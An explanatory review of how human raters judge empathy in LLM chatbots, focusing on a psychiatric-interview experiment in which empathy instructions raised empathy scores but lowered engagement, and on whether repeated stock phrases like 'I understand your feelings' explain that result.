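# Repeated empathy phrases in chatbots and what human ratings make of them

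## What empathy ratings of chatbots measure

Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) now handle conversations in which people expect some sympathy, such as health coaching, support for carers and interviews about mental health. Many designers instruct them to show empathy, hoping that users will feel understood and talk more freely. Chatbots given this instruction tend to use empathy phrases, which are stock sentences of sympathy, validation or reassurance that would fit almost any user, such as "I understand your feelings". To find out whether the instruction works, researchers ask people to score perceived empathy, meaning how far they judge that a reply or a chatbot understood and cared. In some studies that score rose while users' interest in the conversation dropped, and both users and researchers blamed the stock phrases. Whether they were right depends partly on what the score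 measures.

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has slept badly since her father, who has dementia, moved into her spare room. The chatbot replies "I understand how you feel" and recommends a regular bedtime. When she explains that he gets up at three and tries to leave the house, the reply opens with "I understand how you feel" and recommends less coffee. The reply to her third message opens the same way. She sends the same messages to a second chatbot, which offers no words of sympathy. It asks whether she can hear the front door from her bedroom, and later whether her father still gets up at three on days when he has had a walk.

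The chatbot with the repeated phrase sounds kind, and she might well rate it high for warmth. It may do badly on perceived understanding, the part of perceived empathy that concerns whether the chatbot grasped her situation, because it gives her no sign that it has registered the father or the door. The chatbot with the questions could easily get the opposite ratings. Perceived authenticity, a separate quality, is how far she believes an expression of empathy is sincere and meant for her. By the third repetition, she may doubt that the sentence has anything to do with her, even if she liked it the first time.

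Users can doubt that a chatbot's empathy is sincere and still value the conversation. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from office workers who used chatbots for their own problems. One worker, who had mentioned cutting the dog's walks short, wrote that the chatbot's later reference to the shorter walks "made me feel heard". In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbot empathy as a programmed imitation, and one added that people can know this and still take comfort from it.

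### The parts of empathy, and the parts a user can see

Psychologists usually divide empathy into sharing someone's feelings, reasoning about what they feel or believe, and wanting to help them. Zaki and Ochsner (2016) call these experience sharing, mentalizing and prosocial motivation. They argue that the three are separable, since they develop at different ages and draw on largely different brain regions, but that everyday empathy mixes them. In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021) prompted 246 American adults on their phones seven times a day for a week and found that when people reported feeling empathy, the three typically occurred together. However, *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* notes that some researchers reserve the word for sharing another person's emotion while keeping track of whose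 emotion it is, and on that definition a system without feelings has no empathy to measure.

When a person says something kind, it is fair evidence that they understand the situation to some degree and have some wish to help. A chatbot's kind words don't guarantee either, and they can use the language of shared feeling without reflecting anything about the particular user, as the woman in the example found.

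This is one reason why researchers rate chatbots' behaviour rather than their inner states. Another, practical reason is that most empathy questionnaires for humans ask people to describe themselves, for instance by saying whether it upsets them to see someone treated with disrespect. Suh and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully ask a chatbot such questions. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) asked BlenderBot3, a chatbot from 2022, whether it was empathetic. It answered yes, which they rightly treated as worthless evidence, because training may simply have taught it to answer that way. They distinguish inherent empathy, the capacity someone actually has, from perceived empathy, and observe that even between humans we can only estimate inherent empathy through perceived empathy.

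Raters are usually asked about things a user can observe, namely whether a reply names the right emotion, reflects the situation back accurately, or offers help that fits. But careless wording can turn the question into one about the chatbot's inner states. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) had people rate from 1 to 7 whether their conversation partner "had genuine empathy". Anyone who believes that machines feel nothing has a reason to give a chatbot a low rating on that question, whatever it wrote. The same study also asked whether the partner could see the user's point of view, which is much closer to perceived understanding.

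### How researchers collect the scores

Nearly all the scores come from short numerical scales, which differ in what they count as empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four rating schemes. One of them, EPITOME, includes a three-point question on whether a reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern, and "I understand how you feel" would probably earn some credit on it. Raters using Lend an Ear, a five-point scheme, judge how far the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding, and the same sentence should earn almost no credit for that. Two research teams using different schemes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot and both be correct about what they measured.

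In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed a questionnaire specifically for machines. They argued that earlier teams had mostly reworded scales for humans without checking that the new versions were valid. Their experts and test participants reduced 100 candidate statements to ten, which users rate on 101-point sliders. Six statements cover emotional responsiveness ("The system sympathized with me") and four cover understanding and trust ("The system understood my needs"). *Watching AI Think* (2026) used the scale alongside separate statements about warmth and competence, so readers can see which ratings changed.

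People may give similar answers to questions about different aspects of a chatbot's empathy. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' ratings on eight of the nine questions in one scheme, including whether a person would feel understood, validated or cared for, overlapped so heavily that the distinctions looked redundant. Suh and colleagues found that users' ratings of seven aspects of empathy behaved almost like a single scale, although 8.4% of the replies that users rated on every aspect got a good rating for one aspect and a poor rating for another. A general liking for a chatbot probably affects every answer. When a study reports a rise in perceived understanding, checking whether other ratings stayed the same can help show whether the rise was specific to understanding.

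What an empathy rating measures also depends on how much of the conversation raters see. A single-turn rating covers one isolated reply, while a multi-turn rating covers a whole conversation or each turn within it. Single-turn ratings cannot reflect repetition, because a rater who sees "I understand how you feel" once cannot know that the chatbot has already said it four times.

Ratings also differ in who gives them. A first-person rating comes from the person who had the conversation, and a third-party rating comes from someone who only reads it. (Concannon and Tomalin call the user's rating "second-person" because they reserve "first-person" for the party being assessed.) *EMPA* (2026) describes a method between the two, in which raters study a fictional person's worries and temperament and then answer as that person would. An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies in place of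 people, is also a third party.

First-person and third-party scores agree poorly. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Experts reached a median of 0.58 with one another, and an LLM judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.60. But between experts and the people who had asked for support, the median was only 0.11 on the six questions both groups answered. Crowdworkers, the paid online raters used in many studies, did better at 0.33, though Kumar and colleagues suspect that both they and the support-seekers rated generously. The direction of a finding can also depend on who does the rating. Outside readers often score AI replies above human ones, but users in the study by Liu and colleagues scored chatbots below human partners.

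*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic, a standard and a deliberately non-empathetic chatbot for exercise coaching. An LLM judge scored the non-empathetic chatbot significantly lower on all three of its measures, but some users rated it the most empathetic of the three. Those users may have been wrong about the text, but their own answers are the best evidence available of whether they felt understood, since an expert can only guess.

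Until recently, few studies collected enough empathy ratings to compare. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of empathic mental health chatbots published up to September 2023. Sixteen included some human evaluation, but only five evaluated empathy directly, and one had both users and experts as evaluators.

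### Comparing one chatbot with another

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The cleanest comparison is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system or prompt and keep the rest. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise identical versions of Carebot, a support chatbot for carers aged 18 to 25, with and without access to stored documents. Reviewers preferred the version without the documents on 11 of 15 items. The equivalent test for empathy phrases deletes the instruction to show empathy and changes nothing else. If researchers also swap the underlying model, they cannot tell which change affected the score.

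Empathy ratings also depend on who raters think wrote a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Hebrew University Psychology Department, 2025) summarises nine studies in which people found identical AI-generated messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Comparing two chatbots is therefore not a fair test of their writing styles if their replies carry different source labels (what researchers tell raters about who wrote a reply, whether or not it is true).

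Researchers report the results of such comparisons in two main forms:

- A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suh and colleagues found r = 0.63 between users' empathy ratings and how engaged they felt.
- A standardised effect size, often Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In the same data, conversations containing at least one reply that the user had marked as poor got lower empathy ratings overall, with d = 1.14, a large gap by the usual conventions.

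A correlation alone does not show that more empathy would produce more engagement, because raters may give good conversations high marks on every question.

### When the result runs against the designer's goal

Besides perceived empathy, researchers often ask users to rate engagement (how far the chatbot held their attention and made them want to continue) and expertise (how professional it seemed). Neither rating shows whether the chatbot did its job. A study needs a task metric for that, meaning a measure of the work itself, such as diagnostic accuracy or the share of required symptoms that an interviewing chatbot asked about. A user's own report that the task went well is not a task metric. Instructing a chatbot to show empathy can lead to poor results on any of these measures, for different reasons.

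Adding sympathetic language fails most plainly when it lowers the empathy score, meaning that users judge that the chatbot understood or cared less than before. Carebot came close to this. Garg and colleagues trained it on warm, brief example conversations. Reviewers found its replies warmer than those of the untrained model, and an LLM judge chose them in 85% of the pairs it counted. Yet the 45 carers who used Carebot rated its tone 3.73 out of 5, while the 45 who used the untrained model rated that model's tone 4.09. The case is only suggestive, because the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, tone is not quite the same as empathy, and the judge was the same model that had written the training conversations. It does show how a chatbot could pass every early check and still disappoint its users.

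The empathy score can also rise while engagement or expertise falls, as engagement did in an experiment with chatbots that conduct psychiatric interviews. In this case users noticed the empathy and gave credit for it, but something else about the conversation put them off. An explanation that would fit a falling empathy score, such as that people found the sympathy hollow, must also account for the higher score here. Ratings of empathy and of the conversation can diverge even when they are usually correlated. In the study by Liu and colleagues, users who saw more empathy in a partner tended to rate the conversation more highly, but chatbots still scored lower than humans on empathy and higher on the quality of the conversation.

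Some measures would hide this pattern. The developers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's social chatbot, judged its empathy partly by the number of turns in a session. Concannon and Tomalin object that a person may play a computer game all day without thinking it empathetic. If the psychiatric interview researchers had measured empathy by counting turns, they could have mistaken a drop in engagement for a drop in empathy, and might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

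Every rating can also rise while a task metric falls. For example, a chatbot might have to ask about ten symptoms in a fixed number of turns. If it is instructed to be empathetic, it might spend several of those turns on reassurance and ask about only seven symptoms. Users would feel understood, interested and well looked after, and most would not know that the list had ten symptoms. However well it is worded, a questionnaire cannot detect this loss, so someone has to check the transcripts against the list.

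## The psychiatric interview experiment: higher empathy scores, lower engagement

In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots that interview people about depression. They instructed ChatGPT to act as a psychiatrist in an outpatient clinic and asked volunteers to rate the result. The version with instructions to show empathy scored higher for empathy but lower for engagement than the version without them.

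The experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so its results show how an early chatbot performed. Newer models still tend to sound warmer than clinicians but interview less skilfully. In *MentalHospital* (2026), the best models scored higher than human experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) but lower for interviewing professionalism (3.72 against 4.25).

### How the prompt came about

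The team began by asking seven psychiatrists what an interviewing chatbot should do. The psychiatrists wanted it to cover the key symptoms of depression, follow up on what patients said, and show empathy. They wanted empathy because patients who feel supported should speak more freely, and the extra information should lead to a better diagnosis. A high empathy score would therefore not have been enough if patients lost interest.

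The psychiatrists criticised successive versions of the prompt. The first told the model to play a psychiatrist and hold a diagnostic conversation using DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The chatbot asked about almost every symptom at once and gave a diagnosis in fewer than five turns. The team then added a list of eight topics, including sleep, energy and self-harm, and an instruction to ask one question at a time. With this version, the chatbot worked through the list but seemed indifferent to the answers. The psychiatrists also pointed out that if a patient mentions feeling down, a doctor would ask how long it has lasted before going on to the next symptom.

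For the final version, the team described the chatbot's role as that of an "empathetic and kind" psychiatrist. They told it to ask in-depth questions about the duration, causes and manifestations of symptoms, and to use various empathetic strategies, such as understanding, support and encouragement. They included these examples because, without them, the model tended to show empathy with generic phrases like "thank you very much for your answer". So the team had tried to fix the problem of empty phrases before any patient rated the chatbot.

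Short instructions of this kind can change what a chatbot writes. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023), chatbots produced significantly more sympathetic turns when the prompt included a line about personality.

### The chatbots and the volunteers

Fourteen volunteers, who had answered online advertisements, completed the experiment. They were aged 18 to 31, and ten were women. Each filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and the team treated the result as the correct diagnosis. By this measure, four had no depression, three had mild depression, four moderate and three severe.

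Each volunteer then talked to four chatbots in random order:

- D1 had the full prompt.
- D2 had the same prompt without the empathy instructions.
- D3 had the full prompt without the list of topics to cover.
- D4 ran on a smaller language model, which the team had trained on acted depression interviews. The interviews came from a dataset that Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, had published; the chatbot and the dataset share a name by coincidence.

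That dataset is in Chinese, so the conversations almost certainly were too, and "I understand your feelings" is a translation of what D1 wrote.

Volunteers rated each chatbot from 1 to 4 for engagement, expertise, fluency and empathy, using questions the team adapted from earlier work, including that of Yao and colleagues. They judged expertise by whether the chatbot behaved like a real doctor, fluency by whether it moved smoothly between topics without repeating questions, and empathy by whether it could understand and comfort them properly.

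### What the volunteers thought

| Average rating (1 to 4) | Fluency | Empathy | Expertise | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: full prompt | 3.00 | 3.36 | 2.93 | 2.50 |
| D2: no empathy instructions | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| D3: no topic list | 3.28 | 3.43 | 3.71 | 2.86 |
| D4: trained model | 3.14 | 2.71 | 3.29 | 2.64 |

Comparing D1 with D2 isolates the effect of the empathy instructions, which only D1 had. Patients rated D1 0.36 higher for empathy and 0.71 lower for engagement, while ratings for fluency and expertise hardly differed. Patients evidently noticed the empathy and gave D1 credit for it, so the experiment is not evidence that empathy instructions make a chatbot seem less empathetic.

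The 14 volunteers gave whole-number scores, so their averages can be converted back into total points. D1 received five more points than D2 for empathy and ten fewer for engagement. They differed by one point on fluency and one point on expertise.

The empathy question asked about understanding and comfort together, so a patient who felt comforted by D1 but doubted that it understood the problem could still have rated it highly. People also gave credit for something besides sympathetic language. D4 scored 2.71 out of 4 for empathy and D2 scored 3.00, even though the team that labelled the chatbots' behaviour in the transcripts found no empathetic behaviour from D4 and only suggestions from D2.

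### What the transcripts added

Most patients cannot judge a doctor's professional skill, so Chen and colleagues also measured the interviews themselves. They used these task metrics, along with some measures of style:

- *Diagnostic accuracy* is how often the chatbot correctly classified the patient's depression as none, mild, moderate or severe.
- *Symptom recall* is the share of 12 standard topics that it asked about.
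- *Symptom precision* is the share of the symptoms it asked about that the patient really had.
- The *in-depth ratio* is the share of its questions that followed up on an earlier answer.

| | D1: full prompt | D2: no empathy instructions | D3: no topic list | D4: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 25.64 | 24.00 | 22.71 | 40.93 |
| Average length of chatbot's message | 56.84 | 57.13 | 53.75 | 14.36 |
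| Average length of patient's reply | 8.68 | 10.34 | 8.16 | 4.87 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 36.36% | 18.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Symptom recall | 58.93% | 66.07% | 38.10% | 61.90% |
| Symptom precision | 72.40% | 71.93% | 92.24% | 49.61% |
| In-depth ratio | 25.08% | 27.64% | 32.64% | 41.39% |
| Questions per turn | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.22 | 0.92 |

Patients wrote about 19% longer replies to D2 than to D1, and D2 covered more of the topics. Both results were the opposite of what the psychiatrists had hoped empathy would achieve. Chen and colleagues took the longer replies as confirmation that patients were more willing to talk to D2.

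That reading is doubtful, because D2 also asked more questions. All three ChatGPT versions had an instruction to ask one question at a time, but D2 averaged 1.9 per turn and D1 averaged 1.6. Dividing the length of the patients' replies by the number of questions gives about 5.4 for each chatbot. Patients may have written more to D2 because they had more to answer. The engagement rating doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that patients preferred talking to D2.

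D2 had slightly higher symptom recall, covering an average of 7.9 of the 12 topics with each patient, compared with 7.1 for D1. But D1 had higher diagnostic accuracy, at 36.36% against 18.18%, so neither chatbot did better on every task metric. Later experiments give more direct evidence on whether empathy makes a chatbot worse at its task.

### The chatbot without a topic list

D3 had the same empathy instructions as D1. It scored highest of the four for fluency, empathy and expertise, and had the highest diagnostic accuracy. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a more natural conversation. D3 had no list to get through, so it asked fewer questions at a time and followed up more often, and patients rarely had to answer "no". The researchers thought this made patients feel better understood.

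It was also by far the least thorough of the four, covering about 4.6 of the 12 topics per patient, yet the volunteers gave it their highest expertise rating. Its low coverage partly explains its high precision, since a chatbot that asks mostly about problems the patient has already raised will seldom get a "no". A psychiatrist needs some of those negative answers. The human psychiatrists who interviewed simulated patients for the study often asked about mania, hallucinations and other signs of a different condition to rule it out.

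D3 makes D1's low engagement rating harder to explain. D3 kept the empathy instructions, yet its engagement rating was 2.86, above D1 but below D2. Removing either the empathy instructions or the topic list from the full prompt therefore made the conversation more engaging. The team did not test a version with neither, which would have helped to show whether empathy instructions are off-putting in themselves or only when a chatbot also has a topic list to complete.

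### Repetition, or too many instructions

Chen and colleagues had expected D1 to do best, so they reviewed its conversations to find out why it hadn't. It often used phrases like "I understand your feelings" several times in one conversation. They concluded that this made the chatbot seem to be working from pre-written templates, without genuinely understanding the patient's problems.

A year earlier, Yao and colleagues had listed "I could understand your feelings" among examples of the varied empathy their trained model could produce. They had also compared that model with a rule-based chatbot. Twenty evaluators found the trained model more engaging and 11 found it less engaging, a result Yao and colleagues attributed to the model's ability to understand and comfort people. None of their four comparisons was statistically significant at the usual level, but the result helps explain why designers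 expected empathy and engagement to rise together.

The error analysis gives a plausible cause for the repetition. At each turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model tends to imitate the style of its own earlier messages. Once one message has opened with a certain phrase, the next is likely to open the same way. In one example, the chatbot began consecutive questions with "Okay, I understand". The patient had just said that their sleep was "por" (poor), and the chatbot replied that it understood and moved on to diet without asking anything more about sleep.

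This tendency persisted in later work by some of the same researchers. In *Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a later release of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw it copy the format and content of earlier exchanges until whole conversations followed one pattern. The patients were simulated, so the study could not show how real people react to this repetition. Tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next, measures a similar kind of repetition.

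There is little doubt that D1 repeated itself, but the evidence that repetition lowered its engagement rating is weaker. The researchers reached this explanation by rereading transcripts after they had seen the scores, and they do not compare how often each chatbot repeated an empathy phrase. D2 ran on the same model and presumably copied its own messages too, though they contained less sympathy. A direct test would need a version that kept the empathy instructions but avoided the repetition, and the experiment did not include one.

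The empathy rating also fits this explanation poorly. If the repeated phrases had convinced patients that D1 did not understand them, their ratings of whether it could "understand and comfort" them should have reflected some of that doubt, but D1 outscored D2. Perhaps the comfort outweighed the doubt. Or patients may have believed that D1 understood them and still found it tedious, in which case the template explanation is right that repetition was the problem, but the repetition bored patients rather than making them feel misunderstood.

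The team suggested a different cause for D1's lower symptom recall. Its prompt may have contained too many instructions, about empathy and other things, for the model to follow them all and still ask about every topic. They did not apply this to engagement, but it could also explain why engagement improved when they removed either part of the prompt. A chatbot that is trying to sympathise, follow up and complete a checklist in the same few sentences may do all of them clumsily, even if patients do not dislike empathy phrases. Since D2's prompt was both shorter and less empathetic, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Replacing the empathy instructions with other instructions of the same length would have separated them.

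Human psychiatrists used every kind of empathetic behaviour the team counted, but less often than the chatbots. They said real appointments leave little time for such behaviours, and that talking to a chatbot had affected how they behaved. No patient rated them, so it is unclear whether using these behaviours less often would have made the interviews more engaging.

### How much the numbers can bear

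Chen and colleagues report no significance tests, and with 14 volunteers the smaller differences could easily be chance. A paired t-test compares two sets of scores from the same people. Given the published averages, the empathy difference would be significant on this test at the conventional 5% level only if exactly five volunteers scored D1 one point higher than D2 and the other nine scored them equally. If six had scored D1 one point higher and one had scored D2 one point higher, the average difference would be the same but no longer significant.

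The engagement difference would pass a significance test even if three volunteers had found D1 more engaging, provided that most individual differences were only one point. The experiment therefore supports the fall in engagement better than the rise in empathy, though D3's high empathy score makes the rise more believable.

The diagnostic accuracies are nearly worthless for comparing the chatbots. With at most 14 patients, the only counts that match the percentages are 4 correct out of 11 for D1, 2 out of 11 for D2 and 5 out of 9 for D3. Some conversations must have been left out, possibly because the chatbot never gave a clear diagnosis. D1's apparent advantage over D2 is only two patients. If the missing cases counted as failures, the best chatbot, D3, would have correctly diagnosed 5 of 14 patients.

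The model was also poor at this task in general. In *Towards Reliable and Empathetic Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chats*, Lan, Ming and colleagues (2024) gave a version of gpt-3.5-turbo complete interviews between trained actors and asked it to choose among the same four levels of severity. It identified 25% of cases correctly on average, no better than random guessing. It recognised only 2% of the people without depression, and more than a quarter of the volunteers in the earlier experiment were in that category. The low accuracy in the earlier experiment may therefore have had little to do with how the chatbots conducted the interview.

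After the last conversation, the website asked volunteers to adjust their scores so that no two chatbots had the same score for the same quality. With four chatbots and a scale from 1 to 4, each volunteer would have had to use every number once, so the four averages for each quality would add up to 10. The published averages add up to between 11.2 and 12.9. Either they are based on the scores from before the adjustment, or many volunteers did not follow the rule.

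The forced ranking matters because a volunteer who found D1 and D2 equally engaging would have had to lower the score of one. If the published scores mix adjusted and unadjusted ones, the rule may have produced some of the gap between the chatbots, and we can't tell how much from the averages alone. Scores from before the adjustment would not have this problem.

### Which chatbot had which prompt

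The paper also contradicts itself about the prompts. According to the main text and a description in the appendix, D2 lacked the empathy instructions and D3 lacked the topic list. But in the appendix table that gives the wording of each prompt, D2 has the empathy instructions but no topic list, and D3 has the list but no empathy instructions.

The results strongly favour the main text. In the transcripts, D1 and D3 used a range of empathetic strategies and D2 only made suggestions, as one would expect if D2 was the version without empathy instructions. The symptom recall scores also support the main text. With 12 topics and 14 patients, a chatbot could cover at most 168 topics in total. D2's score corresponds to 111 and D3's to 64. A chatbot that asked every patient about exactly the eight topics on the list would have reached 112, so it would be very odd if D3 had the list and D2 did not.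 Most likely, someone swapped two rows of the table.

If the table were right, the test of the empathy instructions would be D1 against D3. Adding the instructions would have lowered engagement from 2.86 to 2.50, about half the drop in the usual reading. It would also have lowered expertise from 3.71 to 2.93 and empathy slightly, from 3.43 to 3.36. So engagement falls whichever labels are correct, but empathy rises only in the usual reading, and without that rise the two ratings would not diverge.

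### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new patients, and later papers by members of the team still cite the 2023 preprint. In one of those papers, Lan, Ming and colleagues blurred the distinction between empathy and engagement. They scored chatbots on three "engagement metrics", one of which was the proportion of replies that contained empathy. They asked volunteers to rate fluency, coherence and empathy, but not engagement. By their empathy metric, a chatbot like D1 would count as more engaging than one like D2, regardless of how engaging patients found them.

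The closest parallel is the exercise-coaching experiment in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, in which 13 people used chatbots built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, over six weeks. They often rated the non-empathetic version as more engaging and useful than the more empathetic ones, much as the volunteers in Shanghai had preferred D2. But the non-empathetic coaching chatbot was designed to be that way, whereas D2 had no instruction to show empathy. The people being coached also struggled to tell the versions apart, so there was no clear rise in perceived empathy alongside the lower engagement. And their step counts increased more on average with the more empathetic versions.

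## The view that repeated phrases make a chatbot seem not to understand

Chen and colleagues blamed their chatbot's low engagement rating on repeated empathy phrases. Their explanation reflects a more general view that people stop believing a chatbot understands them once they notice that it always expresses sympathy in the same words. This view depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

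### The argument in steps

A reply is evidence that a chatbot has understood only if the chatbot would have been less likely to write it without understanding. A sentence that would suit anyone is therefore no evidence. Suppose the woman whose father has dementia initially puts the chance that a chatbot has grasped her situation at 50%. A chatbot that had grasped it might ask about the front door half the time, and one that hadn't might ask one time in 20. By Bayes' rule, the question should raise her estimate to 91%. But if the chatbot opens nine replies in ten with "I understand how you feel", whether or not it has understood, that sentence should leave her estimate at 50%.

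She cannot know this the first time she reads the sentence. People use it more selectively, so she might assume that the chatbot would write it 60% of the time if it understood and 20% of the time if it didn't. On those figures, her estimate of the chance that it understands rises to 75%. When she then gets the same words after quite different messages, she sees that her assumption was wrong, because the words evidently don't depend on what she writes.

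She then has reason to discount the earlier warmth as well, because the first "I understand how you feel" came from the same habit as the third. Her estimate falls back to 50%.

By the same arithmetic, repetition can only return her to her original view of how well the chatbot understands her. To conclude that it has failed to understand, she needs something else, such as advice to drink less coffee when her father is wandering at three in the morning. If two chatbots give equally apt advice and only one keeps repeating the phrase, the argument gives her no reason to think the repetitive one understands less. The argument is also about perceived understanding and perceived authenticity, whereas Chen and colleagues found a fall in engagement. To explain that fall, it needs the further claim that people lose interest in a listener who doesn't seem to understand them.

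People may not reason this way. Kumar and colleagues describe a supporter who answered someone's troubles with "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings because it treated the trouble as something everybody has. Among crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, a third that it demonstrated understanding, and a fourth that it was dismissive. So at least some readers take a sentence that fits everyone as a sign of understanding.

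### Three faults that complaints run together

People who call a chatbot's sympathy repetitive or robotic may be describing any of three faults, each of which needs a different fix.

The argument is about repetition within a conversation. A single user can notice this fault in one sitting, and varying the wording might fix it.

A chatbot can also repeat phrases across conversations. Each conversation might contain "I'm sorry you're going through this" only once, so users don't notice that the chatbot writes it to everyone until they return for another conversation or see a screenshot of someone else's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which LLMs overused certain words and followed set patterns in their sentences and arguments.

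People share some stock phrases too, but fewer than one might expect. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble. Of the 16,975 messages they wrote, 97.5% were unique. The duplicates included "I'm sorry to hear that" and "I am so sorry to hear that", which each appeared 13 times as a complete message. The count covers only whole messages, so it misses stock phrases inside longer ones, and the true overlap must be higher.

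The remaining fault is unneeded reassurance. If someone asks how to word a resignation letter and the chatbot begins by telling them they are not a failure, the sentence is bad even the first time, and rewording it wouldn't help. It's also worse evidence of understanding than a phrase that fits anyone, because someone who had understood the request would have been unlikely to write it. It could therefore lower the user's estimate of how well the chatbot understands.

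Research on apologies suggests another way unneeded reassurance could do harm. Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle (2026), in *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps*, report that apologising to customers who are unaware of a problem can reduce their satisfaction and trust, because the apology draws attention to the failure. Their evidence includes a five-month experiment with a restaurant delivery service. According to MSI's *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?*, when an order was going to be up to 15 minutes late, staff either apologised before it arrived or did not apologise. Similarly, someone told that they are not a failure may start to wonder why the subject came up. However, apologising for a late meal is very different from giving emotional support, and the experiment did not involve people talking to a chatbot about their feelings.

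### Formulaic sympathy between people

Medical training offers a closer comparison, since examiners in many countries mark trainee doctors on whether they show empathy to actors playing patients. Leslie Jamison, a writer who worked as one of these actors, grew tired of hearing "that must be really hard" from student after student, whatever illness she was pretending to have. Atkins and Roberts (2018) quote her in *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings*, their study of a British licensing exam where examiners had similar complaints. One thought a candidate's "I understand why you would be worried" sounded formulaic, as if it had been learned.

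Yet the candidates who passed used empathy phrases more often than those who failed. Atkins and Roberts conclude that frequency was not the problem. The successful candidates differed by loosening the phrases with small conversational touches, as in "Do you know what – I really do understand that".

This is a problem for the argument from repetition. The loosened version contains no more information about the patient than the stiff one, and a candidate could say it to anybody. If examiners found it more convincing, they were responding to how natural it sounded, and a chatbot might get the same benefit from better phrasing without showing any more understanding. However, the examiners were third parties who had heard many candidates, so they were well placed to notice wording that recurred across consultations. A real patient sees one doctor at a time and might never notice it.

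Trainees worry about sounding false. For *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 students training as physician associates, who do some of the work of doctors. The students resented having to make sympathetic statements they didn't feel, and expected patients to notice. A supervising doctor had criticised one student for leaving out such a statement, which the student had thought would sound robotic. The students considered attentive listening more effective than a quick statement before moving on. These are the students' guesses about what patients think, and they concern sincerity more than repetition, since the students thought a forced "I'm sorry to hear that" would fail the first time.

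In customer service, sympathy seems to cause trouble when it displaces work on the customer's problem. Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018) studied video recordings of airline staff dealing with passengers' problems, and expected "relational work" to weaken the benefit of solving them. According to Smart Customer Service's *Customers Don't Want Apologies, They Want Solutions*, this term covered apologising and showing sympathy, and the recordings showed 111 encounters filmed for a reality television programme. One of the researchers reported in The Conversation that effusive apologies made staff less effective at solving problems. According to RetailWire, apologising beyond the first seven seconds would probably backfire, because customers were waiting to hear what the staff would do.

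A stranded passenger can be sure that the person at the desk understands and still want to know about the next flight. Chatbot users may likewise feel understood but want the conversation to move on. This would fit the psychiatric interview ratings better than the argument from repetition, since ratings of empathy rose while ratings of engagement fell. It also suggests a different remedy, since new wording would not make an overlong apology more welcome.

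### What users said about earlier chatbots

Users complained about repetitive chatbots well before LLMs became common. In *Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots*, Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 studies found in 2019 searches. In seven of the studies, users found the chatbot's responses repetitive, and in one of those seven, users said the repetition made the chatbot seem less real.

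In 32 of the 37 studies, the chatbots followed fixed rules or decision trees, so users who suspected that they were reading prepared sentences were often right. An LLM writes a new reply each time, so users would be wrong to suspect the same of it, though its words could still have little to do with them.

The review gives little support to the idea that people who notice repetition stop believing in the chatbot's warmth. It lists three of the seven studies among those in which most participants thought the chatbot responded emotionally. In the study where repetition made the chatbot look less real, participants still enjoyed using it. The review doesn't match up individual users' answers, so the people who complained may not be the ones who felt the warmth, but repetition evidently did not ruin these chatbots for everyone.

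### How much chatbots repeat themselves

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured repetition directly in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They collected 322 conversations, with 1,719 chatbot replies, in which people had sought emotional support from a chatbot. Some came from SENSE-7, the collection of office workers' conversations, and others from WildChat, a large public archive of ChatGPT logs. The researchers used three language models to classify whether each user was seeking support, and kept the conversations where at least two models classified the user that way.

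The researchers focused more on tactics than on wording. They trained a small language model to label every sentence using a list of ten tactics from Gueorguieva and colleagues' earlier paper. They then calculated tactic stickiness, or how often a tactic came back in the next turn. For comparison, they did the same with 315 messages from 50 conversations in which humans gave the support.

| | Pairs of consecutive replies | Shared word pairs | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | Tactic stickiness |
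|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
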